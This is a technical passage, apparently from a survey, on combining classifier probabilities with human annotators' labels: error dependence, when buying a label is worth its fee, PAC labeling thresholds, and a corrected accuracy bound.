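The rule can give badly wrong probabilities when errors are not independent. Suppose A calls image 1 "deer" and a second annotator copies A's label without looking at the picture. The copy adds no information, so the probability of deer should stay at 84.2%, its value after A's label alone. If the system treats the copy as an independent answer from someone as reliable as A, it multiplies by 0.80 and 0.10 a second time and gets 97.7%.

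Deer is still the right choice, and Kerrigan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a rule that assumes independence can pick the best class even when the assumption is false. But a system that has to decide whether to buy another label also needs the probability. Another label can add little at 97.7% but may add more at 84.2%. The copy also reduces the effect of any later disagreement. If B then answers "dog", the probability of deer should fall to 67%, but with the copy included it falls only to 94%.

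Enough copied labels can change the final answer too. Suppose instead that A calls image 1 "dog", B calls it "deer", and two more annotators copy B. The correct result is dog with 75% probability, but the independence rule counts B's label three times and chooses deer with 72%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* constructs a case with only three annotators, two of whom tend to agree even when they are wrong. The independence rule picks the opposite label from the correct calculation even though it uses every annotator's exact error rates, so more gold labels for estimating each annotator's matrix would not have prevented the mistake.

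### What a merged probability leaves out

Even without copying, a merged probability can be right on average but wrong for kinds of image that the annotator could have told apart. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under conditional independence, the merged probability is calibrated with respect to the classifier's information, which means that among images with the same classifier output and the same human label, each class occurs as often as the merged probability implies. They also prove that it is generally not calibrated with respect to the human's information.

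One version of A discussed earlier is 98% accurate on clear pictures and 62% accurate on dim ones, which averages to 80% when the two kinds are equally common. Suppose the classifier gives both kinds the same probabilities as image 1. After A answers "deer", the merged probability of deer is 84.2%, but the correct probability is 98.5% if the picture is clear and 68.5% if it is dim. A can see whether the picture is clear, but the label doesn't include that information, and the confusion matrix averages over both kinds.

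A more sophisticated formula would have the same limit. In a simulation, Nalisnick and colleagues optimally combined the classifier's output with a single human label. The average calibration error was zero across the groups that the classifier distinguished, but across the groups that the human distinguished, it was 0.09 when the human's and classifier's information overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent. They suggest collecting several labels for the same input to show how unsure people are about it, or calibrating the classifier separately within the groups that people can distinguish.

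The rule also goes wrong when the classifier has already extracted all the information in the picture that it and the annotator both see, as in the case mentioned earlier. If that is true of image 1, A's "deer" should leave the probability of deer at 40%, but the rule raises it to 84.2%. A's 80% accuracy must then come from easier pictures, because nobody could be right more than half the time from this one. Nalisnick and colleagues call this effect over-sharpening, and prove that it occurs whenever such a classifier gives every class a probability above zero and is combined with an informative annotator. Merging with a second model trained on both parties' outputs avoids this problem, because that model can learn to ignore a label that adds no information.

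The best-calibrated classifier therefore need not give the best predictions when merged with human labels. Nalisnick and colleagues varied the temperature of VGG-19 on the least noisy ImageNet-16H images and merged each version with sampled human labels. The best-calibrated version never gave the best merged predictions, and they saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10H. In the skin-lesion simulation described earlier, the best-calibrated classifier worked best when the simulated human knew only the patient's details. When the simulated human also used the picture, the third-best-calibrated version worked best, and when the simulated human was a copy of the image classifier, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate merged predictions.

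This pattern still held when Nalisnick and colleagues corrupted the simulated humans' labels. They replaced between 10% and 40% of the labels, either with random wrong answers or with a single class, and their prediction about whether the best-calibrated classifier would do best was correct in 55 of 56 comparisons.

These findings are in some tension with Kerrigan and colleagues' experiment on temperatures, which used the same network and noise level. Part of the explanation may be that their fitted temperature left VGG-19 far from perfectly calibrated, reducing the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy only from 8.5 to 7.2 points. Both experiments are compatible with a best temperature that is close to the calibrated one but not equal to it. Changing the temperature also changes the classifier's weight relative to the annotator's, which could partly correct for evidence that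 the rule counts twice. A builder can allow for this by choosing the temperature that gives the best merged predictions on gold-labelled images, instead of the one that best calibrates the classifier alone.

The merged probabilities can also have their own temperature. At the highest noise level, merging made calibration worse, raising the average gap from 7.3 points for VGG-19 alone to 8.5. Kerrigan and colleagues reduced the gap to 4.5 points by fitting a second temperature to the merged output. This doesn't change any final answer, but it gives better probabilities to a system that uses them to decide about further labels.

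### How often people and models make the same mistakes

How much all this matters depends on how far human and model errors overlap. A common measure is error consistency, written κ. It compares how often two parties are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both parties are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. A κ of 0.4 would mean they are both wrong on 10.4% of images, 2.6 times as many as if their errors were unrelated.

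Recent measurements are similar, and sometimes higher. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and models answered questions about pictures, the models most similar to people reached a κ of about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the rest. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that on distorted images, people shared errors with each other more than with almost all the models. But on a task about how people group visual elements, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measured 0.54 to 0.59 between people and the strongest recent models, higher than for the average pair of humans. A builder therefore can't assume that a person and a model will fail on different images.

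A low κ is weak evidence of independence when the classifier is very accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that κ must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time, an annotator is right 80% of the time, and the annotator fails on every image that the classifier gets wrong. The annotator can't correct any of the classifier's mistakes, yet κ is only 0.08. κ can also exceed zero without violating conditional independence if both make more errors on the same classes. Merging therefore requires measuring how much their errors overlap within each true class.

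Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four language models that accept images to judge whether the same images of damaged goods and similar evidence were real photographs or AI-generated. Whether a person was right on an image correlated only weakly with whether a model was right (0.26 to 0.34), while the correlations between models were 0.66 to 0.84. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the generated images, compared with about 10% expected if their errors had been independent.

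These numbers suggest that a person adds more to a model than a second model does, but they probably exaggerate the difference. Each image had only about two human judgments on average, and chance variation in so few answers lowers a correlation. The models also never mistook a real photograph for a generated one, so part of their agreement comes from a shared tendency to label images as real. Tan and colleagues compared majorities and found that people were right on 18.8% of images where most models were wrong, and models were right on 10.4% where most people were wrong. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2% of images.

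The same study shows how differences in difficulty alone can create dependence. The models caught nearly all of the pictures from one image generator and only 6% of those from another. Four models that erred independently on pictures from each generator would still tend to succeed and fail together across the whole collection. Using a separate confusion matrix for each recognisable group of images, as described earlier for day and night photographs, removes this part of the dependence.

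### Testing and correcting for dependence

With gold labels, a builder can test independence directly by looking at one true class at a time. A recognises 80% of deer and B recognises 60%, so if their errors are independent, they should both be right on 48% of deer images. If they are both right on 56 of 100 deer images, the excess is about four standard errors, and independence is very unlikely. The same proportional excess in 20 images would be less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. Egami and Shin, who propose a general version of this test, therefore warn that passing it with a small gold set does not establish independence.

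Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, which competent annotators produce anyway. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* describes earlier methods that detect copying between websites from the false values they share. In the running example, A and an equally reliable independent annotator would give the same wrong answer on 2% of images, while A and someone who copies A would do so on 20%.

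Kerrigan and colleagues also checked for dependence between the human labels and the network's probabilities. For each class, they compared the network's average probability for the correct answer on all images with its average on the images the human labeled correctly. The two averages would be equal if the labels and probabilities were independent. They were close on CIFAR-10H, but on ImageNet-16H the gap between them grew as the noise increased.

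Without gold labels, testing whether annotators' errors are independent requires at least four annotators. Egami and Shin explain why for tasks with two classes. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of answers, but only seven of the patterns' frequencies are free to vary because all eight sum to 1. A model with independent errors also has seven parameters (the frequency of one class and two error rates per annotator), so in general no frequencies are left over to check the model against. Four annotators supply 15 free frequencies for nine parameters, which leaves six checks on whether the model fits. A builder can also repeat the estimation with different subsets of annotators and see whether the results agree, but they may agree even when the errors are dependent, so this test can't prove independence either.

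If a test does find dependence, the builder can treat the dependent annotators as a single unit that gives a combined answer, as Egami and Shin suggest for related language models. For A and the annotator who copies A, the combined answer "deer, deer" has a probability of 0.80 when the image shows a deer, not the 0.64 that independence implies. The rule then gives the correct 84.2%. The drawback is a large table, since two annotators can give 9 combined answers with three classes and 100 with ten, and the builder has to estimate the probability of each one for every true class.

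Another option is to learn how much weight to give each source. On a log scale, the combination rule adds the classifier's evidence to the annotators' evidence at full weight, so it is a special case of logistic regression. A regression that learns the weights can discount evidence that the sources share. In Kerrigan and colleagues' experiments, this beat the combination rule on ImageNet-16H once there were several hundred labelled images, but not on CIFAR-10H, where the dependence between the sources is weaker.

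*Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) includes the correlation in the probability model, with the independent rule as a special case. The method requires probabilities from every party, so it suits several classifiers better than annotators who give only labels.

### Hiding the classifier's answer

A system can also make annotators' labels depend on the classifier's by showing annotators its predictions. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models people as keeping their own answer when they feel confident. Otherwise they may adopt the AI's answer, and they do so more often if it has agreed with them in cases where they were confident. Annotators who behave like this repeat the classifier's answer mainly on images they find hard, which are likely to include many of the images where an independent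 opinion would be most useful.

The effect on the merged probability can be large. Suppose that A sees the classifier's "dog" for image 1 before answering, and that A repeats the classifier's suggestion on half of all images. When the classifier suggests "dog" for a deer image, A would then answer "dog" 55% of the time instead of 10%. If A answers "dog", the rule with A's original matrix gives dog a probability of 89%, but the correct probability is 62%. An answer of "deer" is as informative as before, because A can only have reached it independently.

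Egami and Shin therefore advise keeping human annotators from seeing other annotations. When a formula merges the labels, this loses none of the classifier's information, because the formula adds it afterwards. When a person makes the final decision, hiding the classifier's answer deprives them of advice that, if good, can make them more accurate.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out when an AI's advice does more harm than good, assuming that people treat it as independent of what they already know. If the person and the AI share little information, showing the advice helps. If they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse because people count the shared evidence twice, and it is best to withhold the advice until the AI is capable enough. If they share a lot, showing the advice is never the best option,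 and either the person or the AI should decide alone. These results come from a mathematical model, and the overlap in a real task is hard to measure.

Some applications have to show the classifier's answer, for instance when annotators correct labels that a model has filled in. The system can still record each annotator's answer before revealing the classifier's, and use only that first answer in the formula. If this is impractical, the builder should estimate the confusion matrix from gold images that annotators label under the same conditions, with a separate matrix for each answer the classifier might display. With three classes, this takes about three times as many gold labels for the same precision. A matrix estimated while the classifier's answer was hidden would give too much weight to annotators who merely agree with the classifier.

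## Deciding whether a label is worth its fee

Bayes' rule lets a system make good use of a label it already has. Before paying for one, the system has to estimate how much the label would help, using only the classifier's probabilities and the annotator's confusion matrix. The simplest rule considers only the classifier. A better one compares the classifier with the annotator, and the most accurate one calculates how much combining their answers would improve the result.

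### Asking below a confidence threshold

Suppose an annotator never makes mistakes. A label then removes the classifier's whole chance of error, which is 1 − m_max, where m_max is the classifier's highest probability. If a mistake costs C, the label is worth buying when

fee < C × (1 − m_max),

which means asking whenever m_max is below 1 − fee/C. Mozannar and Sontag describe the reject option in these terms in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If declining to answer has a constant cost c, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident.

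At A's fee of 0.10, the threshold is 0.90, so the rule selects images 1 and 3 for labeling. But A sometimes makes mistakes, so the rule overestimates the labels' value. It estimates a gain of 0.25 on image 3, but deferring that image to A gains only 0.05. The problem is worse with a cheap, weak annotator like B. B's fee of 0.03 raises the threshold to 0.97, so the rule selects all three images for B, including image 2, on which the classifier is right 95% of the time and B 60%. If B's answers are final, the net score is 1.71, compared with 2.20 for the classifier alone.

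A threshold can still help when people are fairly reliable. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) ranked cases by the algorithm's uncertainty and gave the most uncertain ones to people. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability m, it measured uncertainty as m(1 − m). This worked better than leaving every case to the algorithm or to people, but predicting errors with separate models brought larger gains.

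### Deferring when the annotator is better by more than the fee

If the annotator's answer will be final, the expected gain in accuracy from asking is the annotator's chance of being right on that image minus m_max. The system should defer when C times this gain exceeds the fee. At a fee of 0.10, this rule sends only image 1 to A, which is the division that scored highest in the earlier comparison.

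This rule accounts for A's mistakes, but it undervalues a label that the system will combine with the classifier's probabilities. Montreuil and colleagues' system for numerical predictions avoids this problem. When deciding whether to buy an answer, it takes into account how it will correct that answer. On four test streams, its combined total for errors and fees was lower than those of seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

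### The expected value of a label

If the annotator answers l, the merged answer is the class with the largest m_j φ_lj. That product is also the probability that the annotator answers l and the merged answer is right. To get the expected accuracy after asking, we take the largest product for each possible answer and add them up:

expected accuracy after asking = Σ_l max_j (m_j φ_lj).

The expected value of the label is this sum minus m_max, and the system should ask when C times the value exceeds the fee. For A and image 3, the products are:

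| A's answer | Cat | Dog | Deer | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 0.040 | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| "Dog" | 0.005 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.600 |
| "Deer" | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The last column adds up to 0.835, so the label raises expected accuracy by 0.085. Deferring would reach only 0.80. The difference comes from the first row, where dog is still more probable than cat after A answers "cat", so the merged answer stays "dog".

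On image 1 the merged answer always follows A, so merging and deferring both give 0.80. On image 2 it never does, and expected accuracy stays at 0.95. The next table gives the fee below which each rule would buy a label, when a mistake costs 1:

| | Threshold | Deferring | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, image 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A, image 2 | 0.05 | never | never |
| A, image 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.085 |
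| B, image 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| B, image 2 | 0.05 | never | never |
| B, image 3 | 0.25 | never | never |

At A's fee of 0.10, a label from A is worth buying for image 1 but not for image 3. If the loss from a mistake doubled to 2, the value of every label would double too, and A's label on image 3 would be worth 0.17, well above its fee, but deferring image 3 to A would only break even. These values are for one annotator at a time, and the value of a set of annotators is generally not the sum of its members' values.

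Before counting the fee, merging in an annotator's label can't lower expected accuracy if the classifier is calibrated, the matrix is correct and errors are conditionally independent. Always keeping the classifier's answer would give an expected accuracy of m_max, and always accepting the annotator's would give the annotator's accuracy on that image. The formula picks the better option for each reply, so its expected accuracy is at least as high as the higher of these.

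This kind of comparison is well established. LazySusan, the system in *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012), compares submitting its best answer now with paying another worker, using values that the customer sets for right and wrong answers. *HB-PVI* (2026), a system for recognising people's activities, buys another label only if its expected value exceeds its cost. It estimates that value by simulating 256 possible labels, whereas a classifier with K classes needs only the K terms of the sum above.

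The same method works when some mistakes cost more than others, if the system picks the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable class. Suppose that calling a deer a dog costs 10 and every other mistake costs 1. On image 2, answering "dog" without help has an expected cost of 0.32. With A's label, the expected cost falls to 0.175, because the system switches to "deer" whenever A answers "deer". The label is now worth 0.145, more than A's fee, even though the classifier is 95% sure.

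### When a label can change the answer

A single label has value only if some reply would change the final answer. Take an annotator with accuracy a, better than chance, whose errors are spread evenly over K classes. If the annotator names the runner-up, Bayes' rule multiplies the runner-up's probability by a and the leader's by (1 − a)/(K − 1). The runner-up overtakes the leader when

runner-up's probability / leader's probability > (1 − a) / ((K − 1)a).

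The right-hand side is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 for A and 0.20/0.60 = 0.333 for B. On image 3, the ratio of deer's probability to dog's is 0.20/0.75 = 0.267, so A can change the answer but B can't. On image 2 the ratio is 0.03, too low for either annotator to change the answer. If the runner-up can't overtake the top class, no other class can, because a less probable class would get the same boost from a label but starts further behind.

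If all mistakes cost the same, a label that fails this test isn't worth any fee by itself, however high that cost is. Yet if a mistake cost 3, the threshold rule would buy A's label for image 2, although none of A's possible replies would change the answer. Such a label can still be worth buying as the first of several, since two independent answers of "deer" from annotators as good as A would change the classifier's answer for image 2.

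*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choosing between models. Its method stops buying labels when no other model can overtake the leading one, or when an upper bound on the value of further labels falls below the price of a single label.

With more classes, each particular mistake becomes rarer, so a label can overturn a more confident classifier. For an annotator who is right 95% of the time on ten classes, the ratio of the classifier's probability for the annotator's label to its probability for its own top class has to exceed only 0.006. This assumes that the annotator's errors are evenly spread. If the annotator always mislabels dogs as cats when wrong, "cat" is weaker evidence against dog, and the ratio of cat to dog has to exceed 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, which is nine times as high.

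### A threshold tested on CIFAR-10H

Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Take Expert Advice Judiciously*, used the threshold rule and improved the rest of the system around it. They ask the expert when the fee is below C(1 − m_max), so the fee and the cost of a mistake affect the decision only through their ratio. The rule ignores the expert's errors, although their cost calculation includes them. This omission does limited harm on CIFAR-10H, where the human labels are rarely wrong.

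They first corrected the classifier's probabilities with a single temperature. This left the network miscalibrated on some classes, such as cars, so they clustered the images and fitted a temperature to each cluster. They then merged the expert's labels with the classifier's probabilities instead of treating the labels as final. Finally, they used a separate confusion matrix for the expert in each cluster.

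The table follows these steps for ResNet-110 when the fee is a tenth of the cost of a mistake. The last column adds the fees to the mistakes, assuming that the counts refer to 5,000 test images, as in the paper's final comparison:

| | Accuracy | Labels bought | Mistakes plus fees, per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88.9% | 0 | 11.1 |
| Threshold, expert's answer final | 94.4% | 877 | 7.4 |
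| With one temperature | 95.9% | 1,595 | 7.3 |
| With a temperature per group | 95.75% | 1,563 | 7.4 |
| With merging | 96.0% | 1,563 | 7.1 |
| With a matrix per group | 96.24% | 1,563 | 6.9 |

Most of the saving comes from consulting annotators at all. Calibration raised accuracy by 1.5 points by moving more images below the threshold, which meant buying 718 more labels. A mistake costs ten label fees, so these labels cost almost as much as the roughly 75 mistakes they prevented. Merging and the separate matrices raised accuracy by less but needed no additional labels. Group-wise calibration made little difference at this ten-to-one ratio, though Gupta and colleagues report improvements at other ratios.

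### Thresholds that guarantee a ceiling on errors

Sometimes nobody can put a price on a mistake, but the customer will accept a dataset with up to, say, 5% errors. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, choose the threshold to meet such a ceiling. Their method, PAC labeling, guarantees that the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays at or below the ceiling with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It makes no assumption about how good the model is or how well its stated uncertainty matches its errors. It works as follows:

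1. Draw a random sample of the dataset and buy expert labels for it.
2. For each possible threshold, use the sample to estimate what share of the whole dataset would be wrong if the model labelled everything below that uncertainty, and calculate an upper confidence bound on that share.
3. Find the lowest uncertainty at which the bound exceeds the ceiling.
4. Buy expert labels for every item at or above that uncertainty, and accept the model's labels for the rest.

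Suppose the sample has 500 images. The model is wrong with an uncertainty of at most 0.3 on 15 of them (3%), and the 95% upper bound on that rate is 4.3%. Raising the limit to 0.4 increases the count to 20 (4%) and the upper bound to 5.4%. For a ceiling of 5%, the threshold therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

The method can test many thresholds on one sample without the stricter bound normally needed to keep one from passing by luck. This works because accepting more of the model's labels can only add errors, so the method can fail only if the bound is too low at the lowest threshold where the true error exceeds the ceiling. With a 95% bound, this happens at most 5% of the time.

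With a 5% ceiling on errors, PAC labeling saved Candès and colleagues from buying 60% of the expert labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On three text datasets labelled by GPT-4o, it saved 14% of the labels for political bias in news articles, 18% for misinformation and 28% for headlines' stance on global warming. Fixed thresholds gave erratic results. Buying labels wherever GPT-4o's stated uncertainty was at least 10% left errors in 10.1% of the headline labels and 7.1% of the misinformation labels. Lowering the threshold to 5% left almost no errors in the misinformation data but saved under 3% of the labels. On ImageNet, the 10% threshold met the ceiling and saved as much as PAC labeling, but a builder couldn't have known in advance that it would.

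A ceiling on uncertainty also implies a cost for each mistake. If the uncertainties are calibrated and experts are always right, buying a label whenever uncertainty exceeds 0.2 matches the threshold rule when a mistake costs five times the fee. A builder who thinks mistakes cost far more or far less than that has chosen the wrong ceiling.

The guarantee assumes that expert labels are correct. If experts label 40% of a dataset and get 5% of those labels wrong, 2% of the dataset has errors that the ceiling doesn't count. Reliable labels can also be expensive. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) uses the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the true label in a galaxy classification task, because a single volunteer may be wrong. At one fee per volunteer, such a label would cost more than 30 fees.

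The ceiling applies to the whole dataset, so the error rate among the model's own labels can exceed it. If the model labels 60% of the items and the experts make no mistakes, a 5% ceiling allows 8.3% of the model's labels to be wrong. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, instead limit the average error rate among the accepted labels. They accept a label only if the model is unusually certain compared with cases where it is known to have been wrong.

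*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second threshold, so that a stronger, more expensive model handles the middle range and people get only the most uncertain items. With a 5% ceiling, this saved between 0.4 and 11 percentage points more of the cost than the better of two PAC versions with a single model. These figures depend on the assumption that a human label costs as much as 32,768 words or word fragments of model output, and they exclude the cost of the labels used to set the thresholds.

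A threshold set once can fail when the data change. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) therefore have pathologists check a random 10% of every batch of cell images and adjust the system after each batch. Errors stayed below the 10% target over the long run, while up to 70% of cells needed no expert.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong prices

Overconfidence makes all three pricing rules buy too little, and underconfidence makes them buy too much. Suppose that the classifier gives dog 0.93 on image 3, as in the earlier example of overconfidence, or an underconfident 0.76 on image 2, with 0.13 for deer and 0.11 for cat. The fees below which each rule would buy A's label change as follows:

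| | Threshold | Deferring | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 3, correct probabilities | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.085 |
| Image 3, overconfident | 0.07 | never | never |
| Image 2, correct probabilities | 0.05 | never | never |
| Image 2, underconfident | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At a fee of 0.10, only the threshold rule changes its decisions. Its decision on image 3 improves, but only because the overconfidence happens to cancel the effect of ignoring A's mistakes. On image 2, the rule now pays for a useless label. The overconfidence can also affect the expected-value rule, which would wrongly skip image 3 at a fee of 0.05.

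A wrong probability does harm only if it changes the decision. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a version of this for deferring without fees, where the estimate of the annotator's accuracy only has to be fine enough to separate the inputs on which the annotator is better than the classifier from the rest. A fee changes which inputs should go to the annotator, so an estimate that is good enough at one fee may not be at another.

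A confusion matrix that averages over easy and hard images can also make the expected-value rule buy too few labels. For the version of A who does better on clear pictures than on dim ones, a label on image 3 is worth 0.23 if the picture is clear and nothing if it is dim. With the averaged matrix, the value comes out as 0.085 either way, so at a fee of 0.10 the system never buys the label and misses a net gain of 0.13 when the picture is clear.

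Poor uncertainty estimates waste money in PAC labeling, though they don't break its guarantee. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always right about one group of items but unsure of its answers, so the method sends the whole group to paid experts. When they corrected GPT-4o's uncertainty separately for groups of news sources, the saving on the political-bias data rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

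The loss from misjudging the price of a mistake depends on the rule. If a builder sets the price at 3 when it is really 1, the expected-value rule buys A's label for image 3 and loses 0.015, the fee minus the label's value. The deferral rule sends the same image to A and loses 0.05. The threshold rule also asks about image 2, and if A's answer is final, that lowers accuracy by 0.15 in addition to the fee. The loss can be just as large when the price is set too low. At 0.3, the deferral and expected-value rules both skip image 1 and give up a net gain of 0.20.

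The number of labels bought can depend strongly on the price. In an experiment with one data series, *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) found that doubling the fee from 1.6 to 3.2 reduced the share of cases sent to an expert from 40% to 14%.

Gupta and colleagues' results give an idea of what a larger misjudgment of a mistake's price would cost. When they priced a mistake at 100 fees instead of ten, their full system with ResNet-110 bought 3,002 labels instead of 1,563, and accuracy rose from 96.24% to 97.08%. On 5,000 images, that is about 34 additional labels for each mistake avoided. The additional labels are worth buying if a mistake costs 100 fees, but if it costs ten, they cost more than three times what they save.

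## Selecting among labels already collected

Singh and colleagues collect every annotator's label before deciding whose to use, as do Paat and Shen. This doesn't reduce annotation fees, so it is worthwhile only if it gives more accurate answers than merging all the labels would.

### A lower bound on accuracy

Singh and colleagues' selection method builds on a theorem by Kerrigan and colleagues about merging one label with a classifier's probabilities. If y is the true class and l is the annotator's label, the theorem uses two odds. The classifier's odds for the true class are m_y/(1 − m_y), and the annotator's odds of giving this label when the true class is y are φ_ly/(1 − φ_ly). The merged answer is right at least as often as the product of the two exceeds 1:

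accuracy ≥ P( m_y/(1 − m_y) × φ_ly/(1 − φ_ly) > 1 ).

A's odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4 for a correct label and 0.10/0.90 = 1/9 for a wrong one. The product therefore exceeds 1 if the classifier's probability for the true class is above 0.20 when A is right, or above 0.90 when A is wrong. On image 1, dog and deer have probabilities above 0.20 and cat is below it, so the bound is 0.80 × (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.72. The actual accuracy is 0.80, because the merged prediction is also correct when the image is a cat and A labels it correctly.

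Singh and colleagues extend the bound to several annotators by multiplying the classifier's odds by the odds of every annotator whose label the system uses. They then look for the group of annotators that makes this product largest for the true class.

A higher bound doesn't always mean higher accuracy, though. Adding B's label to A's on image 1 raises the expected accuracy of the merged answer from 0.80 to 0.822, but lowers the bound from 0.72 to at most 0.59. The bound falls because it treats all the wrong classes as a single class with their total probability. When A correctly answers "deer" and B answers "dog", deer is still more probable than either dog or cat, but not more probable than the two combined.

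### A condition missing from the proof

The bound can also be too high to be a valid lower bound. The merged answer is right when m_y φ_ly is larger than m_j φ_lj for every wrong class j. The proof in Kerrigan and colleagues' appendix replaces m_j with 1 − m_y and φ_lj with 1 − φ_ly, which are meant to be at least as large. The first replacement is safe because the classifier's probabilities for an image sum to 1. The second is safe only if φ_lj is no larger than 1 − φ_ly, a condition the paper doesn't state. It can fail because φ_lj and φ_ly are both in the confusion matrix's row for answer l, and although each column sums to 1, a row can sum to more.

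A two-class example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a calibrated classifier gives class 0 a probability of 0.2 on every image, that an annotator answers "0" on 90% of class 0 images and 50% of class 1 images, and that the errors are conditionally independent.

| True class | Answer | Share of images | Product of the odds | Counted as right by the bound | Merged answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
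| 0 | "0" | 0.18 | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | Yes | No |
| 0 | "1" | 0.02 | 0.25 × 1/9 = 0.03 | No | No |
| 1 | "0" | 0.40 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | "1" | 0.40 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Yes | Yes |

The merged answer is always class 1, so it is right 80% of the time, but the bound guarantees 98%. The discrepancy comes from the class 0 images that the annotator labels correctly. On these images, class 0 scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and class 1 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the merged answer is class 1. The proof uses 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 instead of 0.5, which gives class 1 a score of only 0.08.

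Kerrigan and colleagues also state that the bound is exact for two classes. This is true for an annotator who is equally reliable on both, but not for the one in this example. With a single annotator, Singh and colleagues' bound is the same as the original, so the example disproves theirs too.

Annotators with even errors, such as A and B, meet the missing condition, because the rows of their matrices also sum to 1. The condition fails when an annotator mistakes some other class for l more often than they fail to recognise l. For example, it fails for the annotator described earlier who recognises every dog but labels 30% of deer as dogs, because the two entries in the row for "dog" sum to 1.3.

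The proof is easy to repair. Its intermediate step, which Kerrigan and colleagues also give as a separate inequality, compares the true class with the largest rival entry in each list:

accuracy ≥ P( m_y/(largest other m_j) × φ_ly/(largest other φ_lj) > 1 ).

This version doesn't need the condition, and it gives exactly 80% in the two-class example. A builder who knows the matrices doesn't need a bound, because they can calculate the expected accuracy directly by adding up the largest products, as in pricing a label.

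### The greedy rule

Maximising the odds for the true class requires knowing the true class. Singh and colleagues therefore choose a stand-in for it from the labels:

1. For each annotator, take the label l they gave and calculate the odds φ_lj/(1 − φ_lj) for every class j.
2. For each class, multiply together all the odds that exceed 1.
3. Use the class with the largest product as the stand-in for the true class.
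4. Keep only the annotators whose odds for the stand-in exceed 1, and merge their labels with the classifier's probabilities.

Suppose A calls image 1 a cat and B calls it a dog. A's odds for cat are 4 and B's odds for dog are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. All their other odds are below 1, so cat becomes the stand-in and the rule drops B's label. Merging A's label with the classifier's probabilities gives cat 47% and dog 29%, so the final answer is cat. Keeping both labels would give dog 56% and cat 30%, so dropping B's label changes the final answer from dog to cat.

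On image 1, the greedy rule always ends up following A, so its expected accuracy is 0.80. That is no better than asking A alone, and it costs B's fee as well:

| Labels used on image 1 | Expected accuracy | Fees | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's label, B not asked | 0.800 | 0.10 | 0.700 |
| A's and B's, merged | 0.822 | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| A's and B's, greedy rule | 0.800 | 0.13 | 0.670 |

The stand-in depends only on the labels and the confusion matrices. The classifier's probabilities are used only in the final merge, after the greedy rule has removed most of the labels that disagree with the stand-in, so the merged probability is too high. Suppose that five annotators as reliable as A label image 1, and three answer "deer" and two "dog". Merging all five labels gives deer a probability of 86%, but the greedy rule drops the two "dog" labels and gives 99.7%. The final answer is deer either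 way, but a system that used this probability to decide whether to collect more labels would stop too early.

Requiring the odds to exceed 1 also excludes useful annotators, because it means φ_lj must be above one half, which is hard to meet when there are many classes. An annotator who is right 45% of the time on ten classes, with evenly spread errors, never meets this requirement. Yet that annotator's label multiplies the odds of the named class against any other by 7.4, almost as much as the factor of 8 for A's label in the three-class example.

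### Whether more labels can hurt

Singh and colleagues found that accuracy doesn't always rise as more people join, and the greedy rule is a response to that result, which Mallela and colleagues also cite.

If the classifier's probabilities, the confusion matrices and the independence assumption are all correct, dropping labels can't raise expected accuracy, for the same reason that adding one can't lower it, as the section on fees explained. Bayes' rule finds the most probable class given all the labels, so selecting among them can only lead to the same class or a less probable one.

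The principle is old in decision theory. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) credits I. J. Good with a 1967 proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Labels already paid for are free in this sense. The result holds on average, so an extra label can still mislead on a particular image.

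When dropping labels improves accuracy in an experiment, an input is wrong or the system isn't merging its inputs by Bayes' rule, although a small gain could also come from chance variation between test images.

Wrong confusion matrices are a likely cause when gold labels are scarce. Suppose a builder believes B is right 90% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly, when the true figure is 60%. Merging both labels on image 1 then gives an expected accuracy of 73%, compared with 80% for A's label alone. The greedy rule does worse still, because it selects labels using the same wrong matrix and can't detect the error. B's odds in that matrix are 9 and A's are 4, so the rule sides with B whenever the two disagree and gets only 60% right.

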